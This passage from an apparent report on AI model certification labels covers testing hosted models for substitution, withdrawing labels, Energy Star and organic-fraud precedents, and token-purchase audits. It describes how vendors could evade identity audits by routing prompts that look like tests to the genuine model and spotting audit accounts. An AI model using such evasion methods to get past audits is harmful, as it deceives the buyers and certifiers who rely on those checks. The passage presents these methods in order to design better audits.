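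Cai and colleagues made the test harder by mixing answers from an eight-bit compressed copy with those of the original. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service using only the original. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the copy. Trained text classifiers did no better than guessing. These results are discouraging, though mild compression was also the least harmful change in the evidence on refusals.

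A host that mixes in a much weaker model is a greater danger, and *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test for that case. Honest hosts run the same model with different settings, which can make all the answers more likely, or all of them less likely, under the claimed model. The test looks for individual answers that stay unlikely whatever the setting, which are a sign of a different model. One audit takes 200 requests and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, and costs less than $0.16 in charges. With that many requests, other tests that allowed for the same honest settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution. The scoring runs on the tester's own computer, so the tester needs a copy of the claimed model. For a closed model such as Tern-2, the developer would have to do the scoring or give the certification body access.

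Developers can also check hosts for particular faults. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the openly released model Kimi K2, published a tool called K2 Vendor Verifier. It sends each host the same few thousand requests involving tools, such as a search function, and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the hosted model calls a tool in the same situations as Moonshot's copy, and whether it writes the call in the required format. In the early published results, some hosts came close to Moonshot's service, while others called tools far less reliably. Much of Moonshot's advice to hosts was about software versions and settings, which suggests that many were running the right model badly. That harms a buyer who wants to use those tools, as running a different model would. However, anyone can see what the verifier tests, so a host can prepare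 for it.

### Sellers that supply a different model

The clearest recent evidence of substitution comes from a grey market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", sellers that offer access to well-known models without explaining where they get it, often in countries the developers don't serve. The researchers found 17 such sellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they bought access to eight models from each of three popular sellers, 24 services in all.

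They identified the models with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends crafted questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 services matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely. One seller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, yet the seller charged 9% more than OpenAI. Price did not predict quality across the 24 services.

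Zhang and colleagues then measured the error rates of LLMmap and Model Equality Testing on six services they had set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At LLMmap's error rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest services on average, so chance alone doesn't explain eleven.

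Some individual matches are still doubtful. Two services sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model of that size would probably do much worse. LLMmap may have misidentified the model, or the seller may have sent different requests to different models. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, not proof. They left out documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so their figures are weak evidence about an ordinary cloud company like the host of Larkspur Text.

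### How many test items are enough

A scheme owner may care less about a model's identity than about whether a hosted copy performs as well as the one the evaluator tested. Suppose the genuine system passes 95% of the test items and a cheaper substitute passes 90%. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of items for each system:

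n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 435

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. The average of the two pass rates is 0.925. The denominator is the square of the gap, so detecting a smaller gap takes a larger sample.

The tester needs 435 items from the genuine system and another 435 from the vendor's. If two people each spend ten minutes checking every summary, as in the check on new applicants, the work takes 290 hours. When the genuine system's pass rate is already known very precisely, about 185 items from the vendor are enough, so the scheme owner has good reason to test the genuine system thoroughly once and reuse the result.

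A host can make substitution much harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If it sends one in five, its pass rate is 94%, and the gap shrinks from five points to one. The same formula then requires about 8,160 items for each system, nearly 19 times as many. Tests such as API-TAIL can work with 200 requests because they examine the text of each answer, which gives them far more information than a pass or a fail.

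### What a pass fails to prove

A service may pass the test by chance. At 80% power, the test misses one in five substitutes that are worse by exactly the chosen gap, and a larger share of those that are closer to the original.

Two different models can also get nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science benchmark, and it scored 42.93% against 44.61% for the official GPT-4o-mini. By the formula above, a tester would need about 13,700 questions to tell the two models apart reliably. The gap was wider on the mathematics competition, where the scores were 3.33% and 14.44%. The choice of test matters more here than the number of questions, so a scheme owner should include items that cheap models are known to fail.

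A seller can also run the right model badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three shadow sellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on Google's service to about 37% on theirs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money. A clinic relying on the fingerprint alone would have accepted all three services. A hosted copy therefore needs both an identity test and a sample of the label's own tests.

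**A vendor can also cheat the test.** Cai and colleagues describe how a vendor can compare each incoming prompt with published benchmarks, by exact match or by similarity of meaning. It sends any prompt that looks like a test to the genuine model, or returns a stored answer, and sends all other prompts to the substitute. It can also watch for suspicious patterns. Model Equality Testing requires about ten answers to the same prompt, which few real customers request. An account in the certification body's name, or a burst of 435 summary requests in one night, would be just as easy to spot.

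The tester can make an audit harder for the vendor to recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that works on natural requests and needs only one answer per prompt from the vendor. It ranks that answer among many answers the genuine model gave to the same prompt. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks indicate a substitute. The certification body can write new prompts for each audit, use accounts in ordinary names, and spread the requests over several weeks among normal work. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing in test requests every day or every few thousand requests, because a seller can change models right after passing an audit.

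Customers' records could help more than any of these precautions. A business that uses Larkspur Text could give the certification body a random sample of its past requests and the answers it received, leaving out confidential material. Tests that need only one answer per prompt could in principle work on these records, provided the tester knows the settings. The cloud company couldn't have recognised the requests as a test, because the customer sent them for its ordinary work. Clinics would find this difficult, since their requests contain patient notes, but a publisher or a law library could do it easily.

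The results of these tests can also become misleading labels. Zhang and colleagues found sellers in the wider market displaying "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages that buyers had no way to confirm. If a scheme owner lets hosts advertise a passed identity test, the wording should claim only what the test showed, such as "In November 2026, 200 requests to Larkspur Text gave no sign of a model other than Tern-2 version 2.1." The statement should link to the public register and expire at the next test.

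## Monitoring label use and removing withdrawn labels

A clinic can look up label 0417 to check whether it is valid, but many people who see a seal never look it up. The scheme owner therefore has to search for seals that are still displayed after their labels stop being valid, or that appear beside the wrong product, and make the seller remove them. Energy Star has published detailed figures on how well this works.

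### How Energy Star withdraws a label

The EPA's *Disqualification Procedures* (2018) covers products that fail a test after going on sale. The certification body reports the failure within two days. The EPA then checks whether the laboratory made a mistake or the product missed the requirement by too little to matter. If neither applies, it gives the brand owner 20 days to respond or dispute the result. A brand owner that loses the dispute can appeal once and may include new information.

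After a model is disqualified, the brand owner must immediately stop shipping units that carry the label. It has 20 days to submit "product control measures", in which it certifies that it has removed the label from packaging, marketing material and websites, or will do so by a stated date. It must also tell the companies it supplied. The EPA adds the model to a public list, and every two weeks it alerts utilities that have asked for updates.

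The brand owner must never reuse the old model number for a recertified product. An AI scheme gets the same result if applicants promise to give every changed version a new number, since a repaired Tern-2 could then not keep the version number 2.1.

### The 2020 online review

EPA's *2020 ENERGY STAR Disqualified Products Online Assessment* (2021) describes the agency's fifth search for labels that should have been removed. Reviewers searched Google for 527 models disqualified in 2019 and found 307 still presented as Energy Star products, on 1,351 web addresses.

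| Type of website | Incidents | Websites | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand owners' own sites | 46 | 20 | Required corrections and an audit of the whole site |
| Ordinary retailers | 788 | 191 | Asked brand owners whether they had notified the retailer; told partner retailers to correct their pages |
| Grey-market retailers | 401 | 129 | Referred cases to a trade mark monitoring service |
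| Product review sites | 116 | 34 | Referred cases to the same service |

The two kinds of retailer together account for 1,189 incidents. The EPA defines a grey-market retailer as one that sells a product the brand owner did not supply to it directly. Some companies appear in both retailer rows because they were ordinary retailers for one product and grey-market retailers for another.

In all 46 incidents on brand owners' sites, the company had already certified to the EPA that it would remove the label from its website, so a signed promise is not enough evidence that a label has been removed. Most brand owners kept the promise, though. Of the 91 with a product disqualified in 2019, 71 had no such incidents on their own sites.

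The yearly figures, arranged by when the EPA disqualified the models, show how the problem moved to retailers:

| Disqualified in | Models | Still labelled online | Share | Incidents on brand owners' sites | Incidents on retailers' sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 145 | 65 | 45% | 32 | 88 |
| 2015 | 269 | 107 | 40% | 53 | 187 |
| 2016 | 733 | 209 | 29% | 104 | 415 |
| 2017 | 683 | 142 | 21% | 51 | 317 |
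| 2018 | 294 | 139 | 47% | 44 | 348 |
| 2019 | 544 | 307 | 56% | 46 | 1,189 |

The last row has 544 models, but the EPA says it searched for 527 and doesn't explain the difference. With 527 as the base, the share is 58%.

The EPA attributes the high shares of the last two years partly to the growth of online marketplaces. In 2017 it also began using a tool that collects web pages automatically. Better detection may well explain part of the rise since the first review, but it does not explain the jump between the last two rows well, because the EPA already had the tool when it looked for the 2018 models. The number of disqualified models rose by 85% between those rows, but the number of incidents per model also rose, by about 70%.

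The share for 2017 may be low because the EPA skipped a year and looked for the 2017 and 2018 models together in 2019, which gave sellers longer to drop the older ones. If so, many outdated labels disappear within two years as shops update their stock, but that is too slow for an AI label that lasts six months.

These percentages don't measure the rate of misuse across Energy Star as a whole. The search started from models the EPA had disqualified, so it could not find false labels on products that were never certified. According to ENERGY STAR, the EPA audited labels in physical shops only until 2016. The program's page on current integrity work lists a further online review from 2022.

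### Who corrected their pages

Of the 20 brand owners with outdated labels on their own sites, 18 corrected them and certified that they had audited the whole site. The EPA restricted the other two, including by barring them from certifying new products. It also questioned 56 brand owners about retailers that were still selling their disqualified products with the label. Three did not reply, and the EPA restricted them too. The EPA's final list contains three restricted companies, including the American warehouse chain Sam's Club. The agency ended its partnerships with two others that had repeatedly failed to comply.

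This pressure works on companies that want to certify more products. Most grey-market retailers and review sites have no agreement with the EPA, so restricting a partnership doesn't affect them. Many of the review sites were outdated databases of efficient light bulbs, whose operators don't sell the bulbs. The EPA calls pursuing corrections there "resource-intensive and often futile". It referred 204 incidents to the monitoring service, compared with the 517 it had found on grey-market and review sites, and had no results to report when it published the review.

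In about a third of the replies, brand owners said they had no direct relationship with the retailer. The EPA then reclassified the retailer as grey-market and asked nothing more of the brand owner. Many of those replies were probably true, but a brand owner could give the same answer falsely to avoid work. An AI scheme owner should ask for evidence, such as the developer's list of hosts and resellers.

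The incidents were spread over the sites of about 256 organisations, but 24 organisations accounted for roughly half of the incidents, and Amazon alone for about a tenth. A scheme owner with little money should therefore start with the largest marketplaces. The EPA signed up many retailers for monthly lists of disqualified products, which is cheaper than writing to them about each page.

It also now gives brand owners 30 days to correct their websites after it approves their control measures, and it checks the sites on the due date. Brand owners with repeated violations must audit their whole websites, because 11 of the 88 caught over the years had outdated labels on their own sites in more than one review.

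### Testing products already on sale

Energy Star relies on verification testing to find products that have a valid label but no longer meet the standard, which a search for misused labels won't reveal. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* reports that 1,218 models completed this testing in 2023, that the EPA disqualified 74, and that the compliance rate was 94%.

The 6% failure rate can't be applied to all Energy Star products, because not all the tested models are picked at random. Under EPA's *2024 ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2023), the agency may nominate up to half of the models that a certification body tests in each category, and the certification body picks the rest at random. The same rule was in force in January 2026. Nominated models may be more likely to fail, since earlier failures can lead to a nomination. The published total is therefore consistent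 with different failure rates among the models picked at random. If the EPA nominated half of the 1,218 models and 10% of those failed, they would account for 61 of the 74 disqualifications, and the failure rate among the others would be about 2%. If only 5% of the nominated models failed, the rate among the others would be about 7%.

The two numbers also cover different products. Some models disqualified in 2023 had failed in an earlier year, and some that failed in 2023 may not have had a decision by December. The LED bulb figures suggest that this matters. The EPA disqualified 18 in a year when only 21 lamps completed testing. If all 18 had come from those 21, the failure rate would have been about 86%, an implausible jump from 11% in 2020.

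An average across such different products means little anyway. Bulbs, light fittings and decorative light strings accounted for 132 of the tests and 45 of the disqualifications. All other products had 29 disqualifications in 1,086 tests, or under 3%. An AI scheme owner can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the random results separately, broken down by product type, and counting each failure in the year of the test.

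### Searching for misused AI labels

The owner of the invented label needs random searches to estimate how common misuse is and targeted searches to find as much of it as possible.

For the random search, it first builds a list of pages that show the seal or mention the scheme, using search engines, image search, app stores and cloud marketplaces. It then draws pages from the list at random. If 2% of the listed pages misuse the label, the chance that *n* random pages include no misuse is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the owner needs

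0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

or 149 pages. For a misuse rate of 1% it needs 299. At five minutes a page, 149 pages take about 12 hours, so the owner could repeat the search every month.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every misuse. If the reviewer misses one in three, the sample must grow from 149 to 224 pages. If a reviewer who misses nothing finds no misuse in 149 pages, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate on its list is below 2%. That result doesn't cover pages the owner never listed, such as tender documents or pages behind a login. The sample is also too small to measure the rate precisely. Three misuses in 149 pages would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to nearly 6%.

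For each page, the reviewer compares the label number, product, version and end date with the public register, reads the words beside the seal, and saves a dated copy. Briefdesk's plain statement that it runs on Tern-2 is a permitted component claim, so the reviewer should take no action on it.

Targeted searches start where misuse is most likely: products whose labels have ended, sellers that have broken the rules before, and products built on a labelled model. A search for pages that mention Tern-2 and show the seal should lead to WardNote. The owner should exclude these results from its estimate of misuse, or it will repeat the mistake made in interpreting the 94% figure.

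The owner can avoid much of the searching by hosting the seal image itself. A seller links to the image on the owner's server instead of copying it. When a label ends, the owner replaces that image with the words "label withdrawn", and every page that links to it changes at once. The server's records also show which websites use the seal. This would remove most of the outdated labels left by careless sellers, which probably make up much of Energy Star's problem, although a dishonest seller could still paste in a copy.

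Complaints can reveal misuse that searches miss, because a clinic sees the tender documents that vendors send it. Competitors will complain too, with obvious motives but often with good information. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2007) recommended a systematic method for monitoring label misuse, resolving it and following it up. For complaints, that means giving each one a case number and a decision date, and telling the complainant the outcome.

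### Retesting after updates

The developer must report any change that the scope statement lists as ending the label or requiring a retest. The scheme owner should also read release notes and run the identity tests on hosted copies. Checking a random sample of products from the register each quarter can catch changes that nobody reported.

Energy Star lets a brand owner ask for a different product model if the one selected for testing was also tested the year before. This is reasonable for refrigerators, but an AI scheme should not allow it, because a host can switch to a cheaper AI model the day after passing.

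The scheme owner can keep costs down by testing in two stages, as the Department of Energy (DOE) did with appliances. According to DOE's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Program* (2021), it aimed to test a randomly chosen fifth of the models in selected categories, such as 82 of 405 refrigerators. If a first screening test suggested a problem, a second stage determined whether the product complied. For Tern-2, the first stage could be the 200-document sample for new applicants, with the same threshold, and the second could be the full test on 1,000 new documents.

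The full test can also give the wrong result by chance. The label allows invented facts in up to 5% of summaries, so a model fails if they appear in 51 or more of 1,000 summaries. A model with a true rate of 4.5% would fail about one test in five. If the scheme owner withdraws the label only after a second failure on new documents, that model's risk of losing its label falls to about 4%. However, a model with a true rate of 6%, which should lose its label, would keep it about one time in five. A second test is therefore sensible after a narrow failure, but after a result of 9% it would only delay the withdrawal.

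### Removing the label

Energy Star's procedure would be too slow for AI. If a brand owner uses all the time it has, the two days for reporting, the two 20-day periods and the 30 days for websites add up to 72 days, before counting the time the EPA needs for its own decisions. That is 40% of the life of label 0417. The shorter deadlines in the licence allow a procedure like this:

1. On the day a failure is confirmed, the scheme owner marks the label "suspended" in the register and the signed status list, changes the hosted seal, and sends the label holder the evidence.
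2. On the same day, the scheme owner writes to every registered seller. The label holder writes to its hosts and resellers, which pass the notice on.
3. Within two working days, all of them remove the seal from websites and online listings. The scheme owner checks every known page on the third day.
4. The label holder has ten working days to dispute the result. If it doesn't, or if it loses, the status becomes "withdrawn".
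5. After 30 days, the scheme owner checks printed and downloadable material, and after 90 days it searches for the label number once more.

Step 2 should work better for hosted models than for light bulbs. A bulb manufacturer may not know which shops stock its products, but a cloud company knows every account that rents Tern-2 and can send the notice to all of them, including the maker of WardNote. Notifying users is harder for models that anyone can download, because the developer may have no list of them. Like the grey-market retailers, sellers that hide where they get their models will ignore notices.

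The notice has to be specific enough for a seller to act on. Natural Resources Canada's *Update to the ENERGY STAR Disqualified Products List* lists the brand and model number of each product removed, including at least a dozen ceiling fans sold by Home Depot. A notice withdrawing an AI label needs the label number, the version, every registered product name, the reason and the removal date. It should include a replacement sentence that sellers can paste in, such as "The label for Tern-2 version 2.1 ended on 3 December 2026."

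A labeling scheme should give companies more time to fix missing paperwork than a failed test. EPA's *2021 Suspension Notice Letter* was a template for brand owners that had not submitted their sales figures. It lists three reminders sent over about two months, then explains that the EPA has removed the company from its website and how the company can return. An AI scheme could be as lenient about a late contact form, but not about an unreported model change.

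When a vendor puts the seal on a product that never earned it, the scheme owner should act against the vendor's page and leave the developer's label in place. The seal's misuse on the WardNote page doesn't make Tern-2 any worse. The developer should face consequences only if it encouraged the misuse or refused to pass on the notice. If the vendor ignores every request, the scheme owner can still complain to the hosting company or marketplace, and then pursue fines or a lawsuit.

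### Appeals by accused vendors

People monitoring label use will sometimes accuse the wrong company. Someone unconnected to the company may have written the page, or the evaluator may have bought access from a seller that only claimed to offer Tern-2. An automatic search may also flag a truthful component claim.

Energy Star lets a product keep its label while the brand owner disputes a failed test. This protects a wrongly accused company, but shoppers keep buying a product that may not meet the standard. A refrigerator that fails means a higher electricity bill. An invented fact in an AI summary can do more damage, so a failed full test should suspend the label at once, and the appeal should be quick. The register can show "suspended, appeal pending" until the decision. Someone accused of misusing a seal loses less by waiting, since the product can stay on sale without the seal.

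Both rounds of appeal in Energy Star take place inside the EPA. In 2011, GAO asked the agency to consider whether it needed independent review. According to GAO, the EPA completed an assessment in April 2015 of how it had handled almost 300 test failures since 2012. By then it had added layers of internal review, and it concluded that independent review was unnecessary. The added layers may well have reduced mistakes, but the agency was judging its own procedure. A private AI scheme has less excuse for keeping review internal, because it can appoint an outside reviewer by contract.

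That outsider should receive the saved page or the model's original answers, and decide within ten working days. The answers must be kept because a hosted model may have changed since the test, making the test impossible to repeat. The vendor can ask a second evaluator to rescore the same answers. The scheme owner has to prove its case. Companies that never signed a licence should have the same right of appeal.

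If the vendor wins the appeal, the scheme owner restores the label that day, sends a correction to everyone who received the original notice, and repays the vendor's costs. The register should keep the suspension in its history, with a note that the appeal succeeded, so that a buyer who remembers the suspension can find the explanation.

### Who pays

Brand owners pay for ENERGY STAR verification testing. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products* explains that each certification body chooses which products to test from those it has certified. A body that finds many failures calls its own earlier decisions into question and annoys its customers. The EPA's nominations and the independent laboratories limit this conflict of interest, but an AI scheme owner can go further by assigning the retest to an evaluator that did not work on the original assessment.

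Testing takes far more time than searching. Reading the 200-document sample takes about 67 hours, so the full test takes about 333. A vendor that edits its standing instructions every month and needs a full retest each time would spend 4,000 hours a year on testing, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Releasing its edits quarterly would cut this to about 1,300 hours.

It is probably fairest for all label holders to pay an annual fee, scaled to their sales, that covers the searches, the random tests and the appeals. A holder that changes its product would pay for the retest, because it chose the change and its timing. The annual fees should also cover tests that follow a complaint, with the cost recovered only from holders whose products fail. Otherwise a large competitor could make a small vendor pay for repeated tests by filing unfounded complaints.

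Schemes can also waste money by testing the same product twice. GAO warned that the EPA and the Department of Energy risked doing this in their Energy Star tests, and recommended that the EPA tell the department which models it had selected. The EPA objected that this could take a lot of work. AI certification bodies could avoid duplicate tests by sharing a list of planned tests, hidden from label holders.

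## Tracing and penalising label fraud

Searches and retests work well against careless sellers, but less well against a vendor that holds a valid label, supplies a cheaper model to many of its customers and keeps false records to hide the substitution. The US organic programme has faced this kind of fraud for years, and its cases show which records expose it.

*National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), a US Department of Agriculture rule, calls organic products "credence goods", meaning that buyers can't easily verify the quality they pay for. Corn from a sprayed field looks like corn from an organic one. A clinic that reads an AI summary has much the same difficulty verifying its quality.

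Organic goods also pass through traders who can change the paperwork without touching the goods themselves. In one of USDA's examples, corn goes through an uncertified trader, an uncertified warehouse and an uncertified broker before it reaches the company that supplies the feed mill. The AI supply chain from Tern-2 to WardNote is shorter but has the same weakness. The comparison is limited because a farmer can sell a tonne of corn only once, whereas anyone who holds a model's file can copy it without limit. Records of quantity are therefore weaker evidence for software, unless the seller pays for each use.

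### Randy Constant's grain

Between 2010 and 2017, Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, over 90% of which he falsely marketed as organic. The scheme involved at least $142 million in sales, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa. His 2016 sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans. Most of his grain became animal feed, so livestock farmers unknowingly sold non-organic meat as organic.

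Constant held organic certification, so requiring it did not prevent his fraud. Feed Strategy's *Sentences handed down to 4 in US organic fraud scheme* reports that one of his companies held organic certificates for corn and soybeans in Missouri and Nebraska, while another, an Iowa brokerage, sold the grain. He told customers it came from his certified fields, but he bought some from other growers, used forbidden chemicals on some of the certified fields, and mixed organic grain with ordinary grain. The purchased grain accounted for most of the loss, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty for His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme* (2020). Inspecting the certified fields could not reveal problems with that grain, because it was grown elsewhere.

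The prosecutors credit the FBI and USDA's inspector general with the investigation but don't explain what first led investigators to Constant. An auditor with the books of both companies could probably have caught him years earlier, since he must have sold far more than his certified fields produced. A judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison in August 2019.

### The soybeans on the *Four Diamond*

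In November 2016 a ship named the *Four Diamond* brought 16,250 tonnes of soybeans to the United States. USDA's *Revocation of Certification* (2017) describes how they came to be certified as organic. Hakan Organics, a trader in Dubai, imported four loads of soybeans from Ukraine to Turkey. Before they left Ukraine, someone had fumigated them with aluminium phosphide, which organic rules prohibit. A related Turkish company, Beyaz Agro, then asked the certifier Kiwa-BCS for organic certificates for the combined cargo. Beyaz Agro submitted inspection certificates for Russian organic soybeans and left out every document that named Ukraine. Its invoices to the certifier described the beans as organic, but the importer's copies described them only as "non-GMO". Kiwa-BCS issued the certificates three days later.

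The certificates were therefore genuine, and a buyer who checked them with the certifier would have found nothing wrong. The Washington Post broke the story in May 2017, in an article that The Bullvine reposted as *The labels said ‘organic.’ But these massive imports of corn and soybeans*. The Post found that the price had risen from about $360 a ton to almost $600 on the way, adding roughly $4 million to the cargo's value.

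Plant-health certificates, which governments issue to keep out pests, revealed the fraud. The Turkish certificate for the cargo cited the four Ukrainian ones, which recorded the fumigation. The Post followed this trail using records from an industry insider, and USDA investigators confirmed the trail with both governments. By the time officials sampled the cargo at the Californian warehouse, about 21 million of the 36 million pounds had gone to customers.

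USDA had received warnings. Modern Farmer's *Dirty Feed, Done Dirt Cheap* (2018) reports that John Bobbe, who ran a farmers' cooperative, gave the organic programme the names of other suspicious ships in September 2016. He says officials told him it was too late to investigate. Imports of organic corn from Turkey had also risen suspiciously fast, from 15,000 tonnes in 2014 to more than 399,000 in 2016, although converting a farm to organic production can take three years. *The Turkish Infiltration of* (2018), by the Cornucopia Institute, an organic advocacy group, argues that the region's reported organic acreage could not support the tonnage imported, a comparison USDA could have made without inspecting any cargo.

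The Post examined two other shipments, each of 46 million pounds of corn. Perdue Agribusiness refused one because it couldn't confirm the paperwork, and DFI Organics rejected the other. Sellers continued to offer the second shipment to other customers, who may not have known that DFI had rejected it. The owner of an AI label should give buyers a way to report such refusals, so that it can investigate before the next sale.

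Beyaz Agro admitted that the beans were conventional and lost its certification in June 2017. Hakan Organics appealed, arguing that Beyaz Agro's head, Goksal Beyaz, had acted without Hakan's authority. USDA's *Administrator's Decision* rejected this defence. Goksal Beyaz had a business card from each company, the companies had shared a stand at a trade fair, and he had signed Hakan's contract with the American sales agent. An AI scheme owner will hear similar arguments from vendors that blame a reseller, so its licence should make label holders responsible for anyone who sells on their behalf.

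### The inspector general's findings

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *National Organic Program International Trade Arrangements and Agreements* (September 2017) found that the organic programme had no system for verifying import certificates at the seven American ports of entry the office visited. Only 40 of more than 21,800 customs codes identified organic products, so officials couldn't track most organic imports. When port inspectors found pests in an organic shipment, its owner could have it treated with the same chemicals as ordinary food, and the programme had no reliable way to prevent its sale as organic afterwards. USDA accepted all nine of the report's recommendations, but customs officials had warned that they had limited capacity and no authority to review organic papers.

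Checking import certificates at the port would not have stopped the *Four Diamond*, because the programme then required them only from countries whose organic standards it had recognised as equivalent, and Turkey was not one of them. Comparing the organic papers with the fumigation record would have worked much better, because the two came from different bodies with different purposes. For an AI product, the closest equivalent to the fumigation record is the cloud company's bill.

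### The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule

In January 2023, USDA published a new rule that closes several of the gaps these frauds exploited. Companies have had to comply since 19 March 2024.

Most businesses that trade or broker unpackaged organic goods now need certification, even if they never touch them. USDA expected this to bring in 3,364 companies, 1,985 of them American. A South Dakota case shows why brokers need certification. USDA revoked the certificates of a business that had allegedly sold $71 million of falsely labelled grain, but the people responsible continued through new brokerages, which didn't need certificates at the time.

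**Import certificates.** With a few exceptions, such as food donations, all organic imports need a certificate that the exporter's certifier creates in USDA's database. USDA compares these certificates with customs data to find invalid certificate numbers, excess quantities and exporters that have lost their certification. A certificate can cover a season's shipments up to a set volume, so Mexican and Canadian growers don't have to request one for every truck.

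Certifiers must inspect at least 5% of their clients without notice each year, although they may call up to four hours ahead where access or safety requires it. Most certifiers already inspected that many, so the requirement changes less than it seems to. At every annual inspection, they must also trace products back to the last certified supplier and check that quantities balance. They trace riskier products further along the supply chain and must share information with other certifiers.

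The rule still exempts several groups, including producers and handlers with organic sales of $5,000 a year or less, most shops, transport companies, and warehouses that handle only sealed, tamper-evident packages. The warehouse exemption makes sense because a broken seal is visible. A hosted model has no such seal, so an AI scheme shouldn't exempt a cloud company on this ground unless secure hardware attests to what the company is running.

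USDA put the rule's cost at an average of $19.3 million a year and its benefits at $32.9 million, using a 3% discount rate. To estimate the benefits, USDA assumed from studies of food fraud that 2% of organic products were fraudulent, which gave a loss of about $109 million a year in price premiums. It then assumed that the rule would halve the fraud, and counted only half of that reduction as a gain to society. On these figures, the benefits would still cover the costs if the rule cut fraud by only about 30%.

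The 2% may be too low. If organic grain sells for twice the ordinary price, as the Post says organic products routinely do, Constant alone took around $9 million a year in false premiums from a smaller market. However, one exceptional case can't establish a general rate.

Published results of earlier crackdowns are encouraging but hard to interpret. After USDA tightened its oversight in 2018 and 2019, at least 180 operations around the Black Sea, or 60%, lost certification. The region's share of American organic grain and oilseed imports, by value, fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018. USDA's *Organic Oversight and Enforcement* (2018) reports that officials blocked three shipments, including about 39,000 tonnes of corn. In India, the number of certified operations fell from 4,023 to 1,471 after USDA stopped letting an Indian agency accredit certifiers.

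USDA treats these falls as a sign of how much fraud there had been, but some honest farms may also have left because certification became more expensive or difficult. These figures all predate the March 2024 deadline, so they can't show whether the rule works. Counts of revoked certificates would be a poor measure, because they rise both when fraud grows and when inspectors get better at finding it. A better measure would be the yearly share of randomly chosen companies whose quantities fail to balance.

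### A quantity-balance audit

The audit compares everything a company could have sold as organic with everything it did with those goods. Here are the accounts of an invented corn dealer:

| Organic corn for the year, in tonnes | Coming in | Going out |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 200 | |
| Harvest from certified fields | 1,500 | |
| Purchases from certified suppliers | 800 | |
| Sales | | 3,400 |
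| Losses in cleaning and drying | | 50 |
| Stock on 31 December | | 150 |
| **Total** | **2,500** | **3,600** |

The dealer has accounted for 1,100 tonnes more than it had. Unless the books contain a mistake, at least 1,100 of the 3,400 tonnes it sold, about a third, did not come from a certified source.

A dishonest dealer could close the gap by claiming a harvest of 2,600 tonnes, so the auditor should also check the yield. If the certified fields cover 200 hectares, the claimed yield would be 13 tonnes a hectare instead of 7.5. The auditor can compare that with yields on neighbouring organic farms to judge whether it is believable.

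Even a correct balance doesn't prove that the grain is organic. When Constant sprayed his certified fields, the quantity of grain stayed the same. The *Four Diamond* papers would also have balanced, because Beyaz Agro's inspection certificates covered 26,244 tonnes of Russian soybeans, far more than the cargo. Only tracing the beans from the ship back to the farm would have led to Ukraine. The unused 9,994 tonnes on those certificates could also have covered another false cargo through a different certifier, so certifiers need to share information.

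### Comparing a vendor's sales with its purchases

A similar audit can expose an AI vendor that claims to use a labelled model but sends much of its work to a cheaper one. Briefdesk, the invented product that splits documents and sends the parts to Tern-2, is a good example. Suppose its vendor buys access through Larkspur Text and pays for each token. In November it bills its customers for 40,000 documents. On average it cuts a document into six parts of 2,000 tokens and adds 300 tokens of instructions to each part. Its purchases of input should be about

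40,000 × 6 × (2,000 + 300) = 552 million tokens.

The cloud company's invoice shows 331.2 million. The missing 220.8 million tokens are enough for 16,000 documents, or 40% of those billed.

The vendor may have a good explanation. But if customers uploaded 2,000 documents twice and Briefdesk reused its earlier summaries, that would still leave 14,000 documents unaccounted for. Failed requests can't explain the rest, because repeating them would increase Briefdesk's purchases. The certification body should get the total directly from the cloud company, with the vendor's consent, because in the soybean case the certifier and the importer held different versions of the same invoices.

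This check complements the identity tests. A vendor that sends one request in five to a cheaper model is hard to catch by studying its answers, but its purchases will be about 20% too low. The comparison needs some tolerance because document lengths vary and the vendor may change its instructions. With a tolerance of 10%, a vendor could divert just under a tenth of its requests without raising suspicion.

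A vendor could also defeat the check by buying the full amount from Tern-2, discarding the answers and supplying another model's, though this would remove the savings that usually motivate the fraud. It would be cheaper for the vendor to count purchases made for another product towards this one, so the auditor has to match all purchases on the vendor's account to the products that used them. If customers pay a flat subscription, their bills don't show how much they used, and the auditor depends on the vendor's usage logs. A dishonest vendor can shorten these logs, so the auditor should compare them with a few customers' own records.

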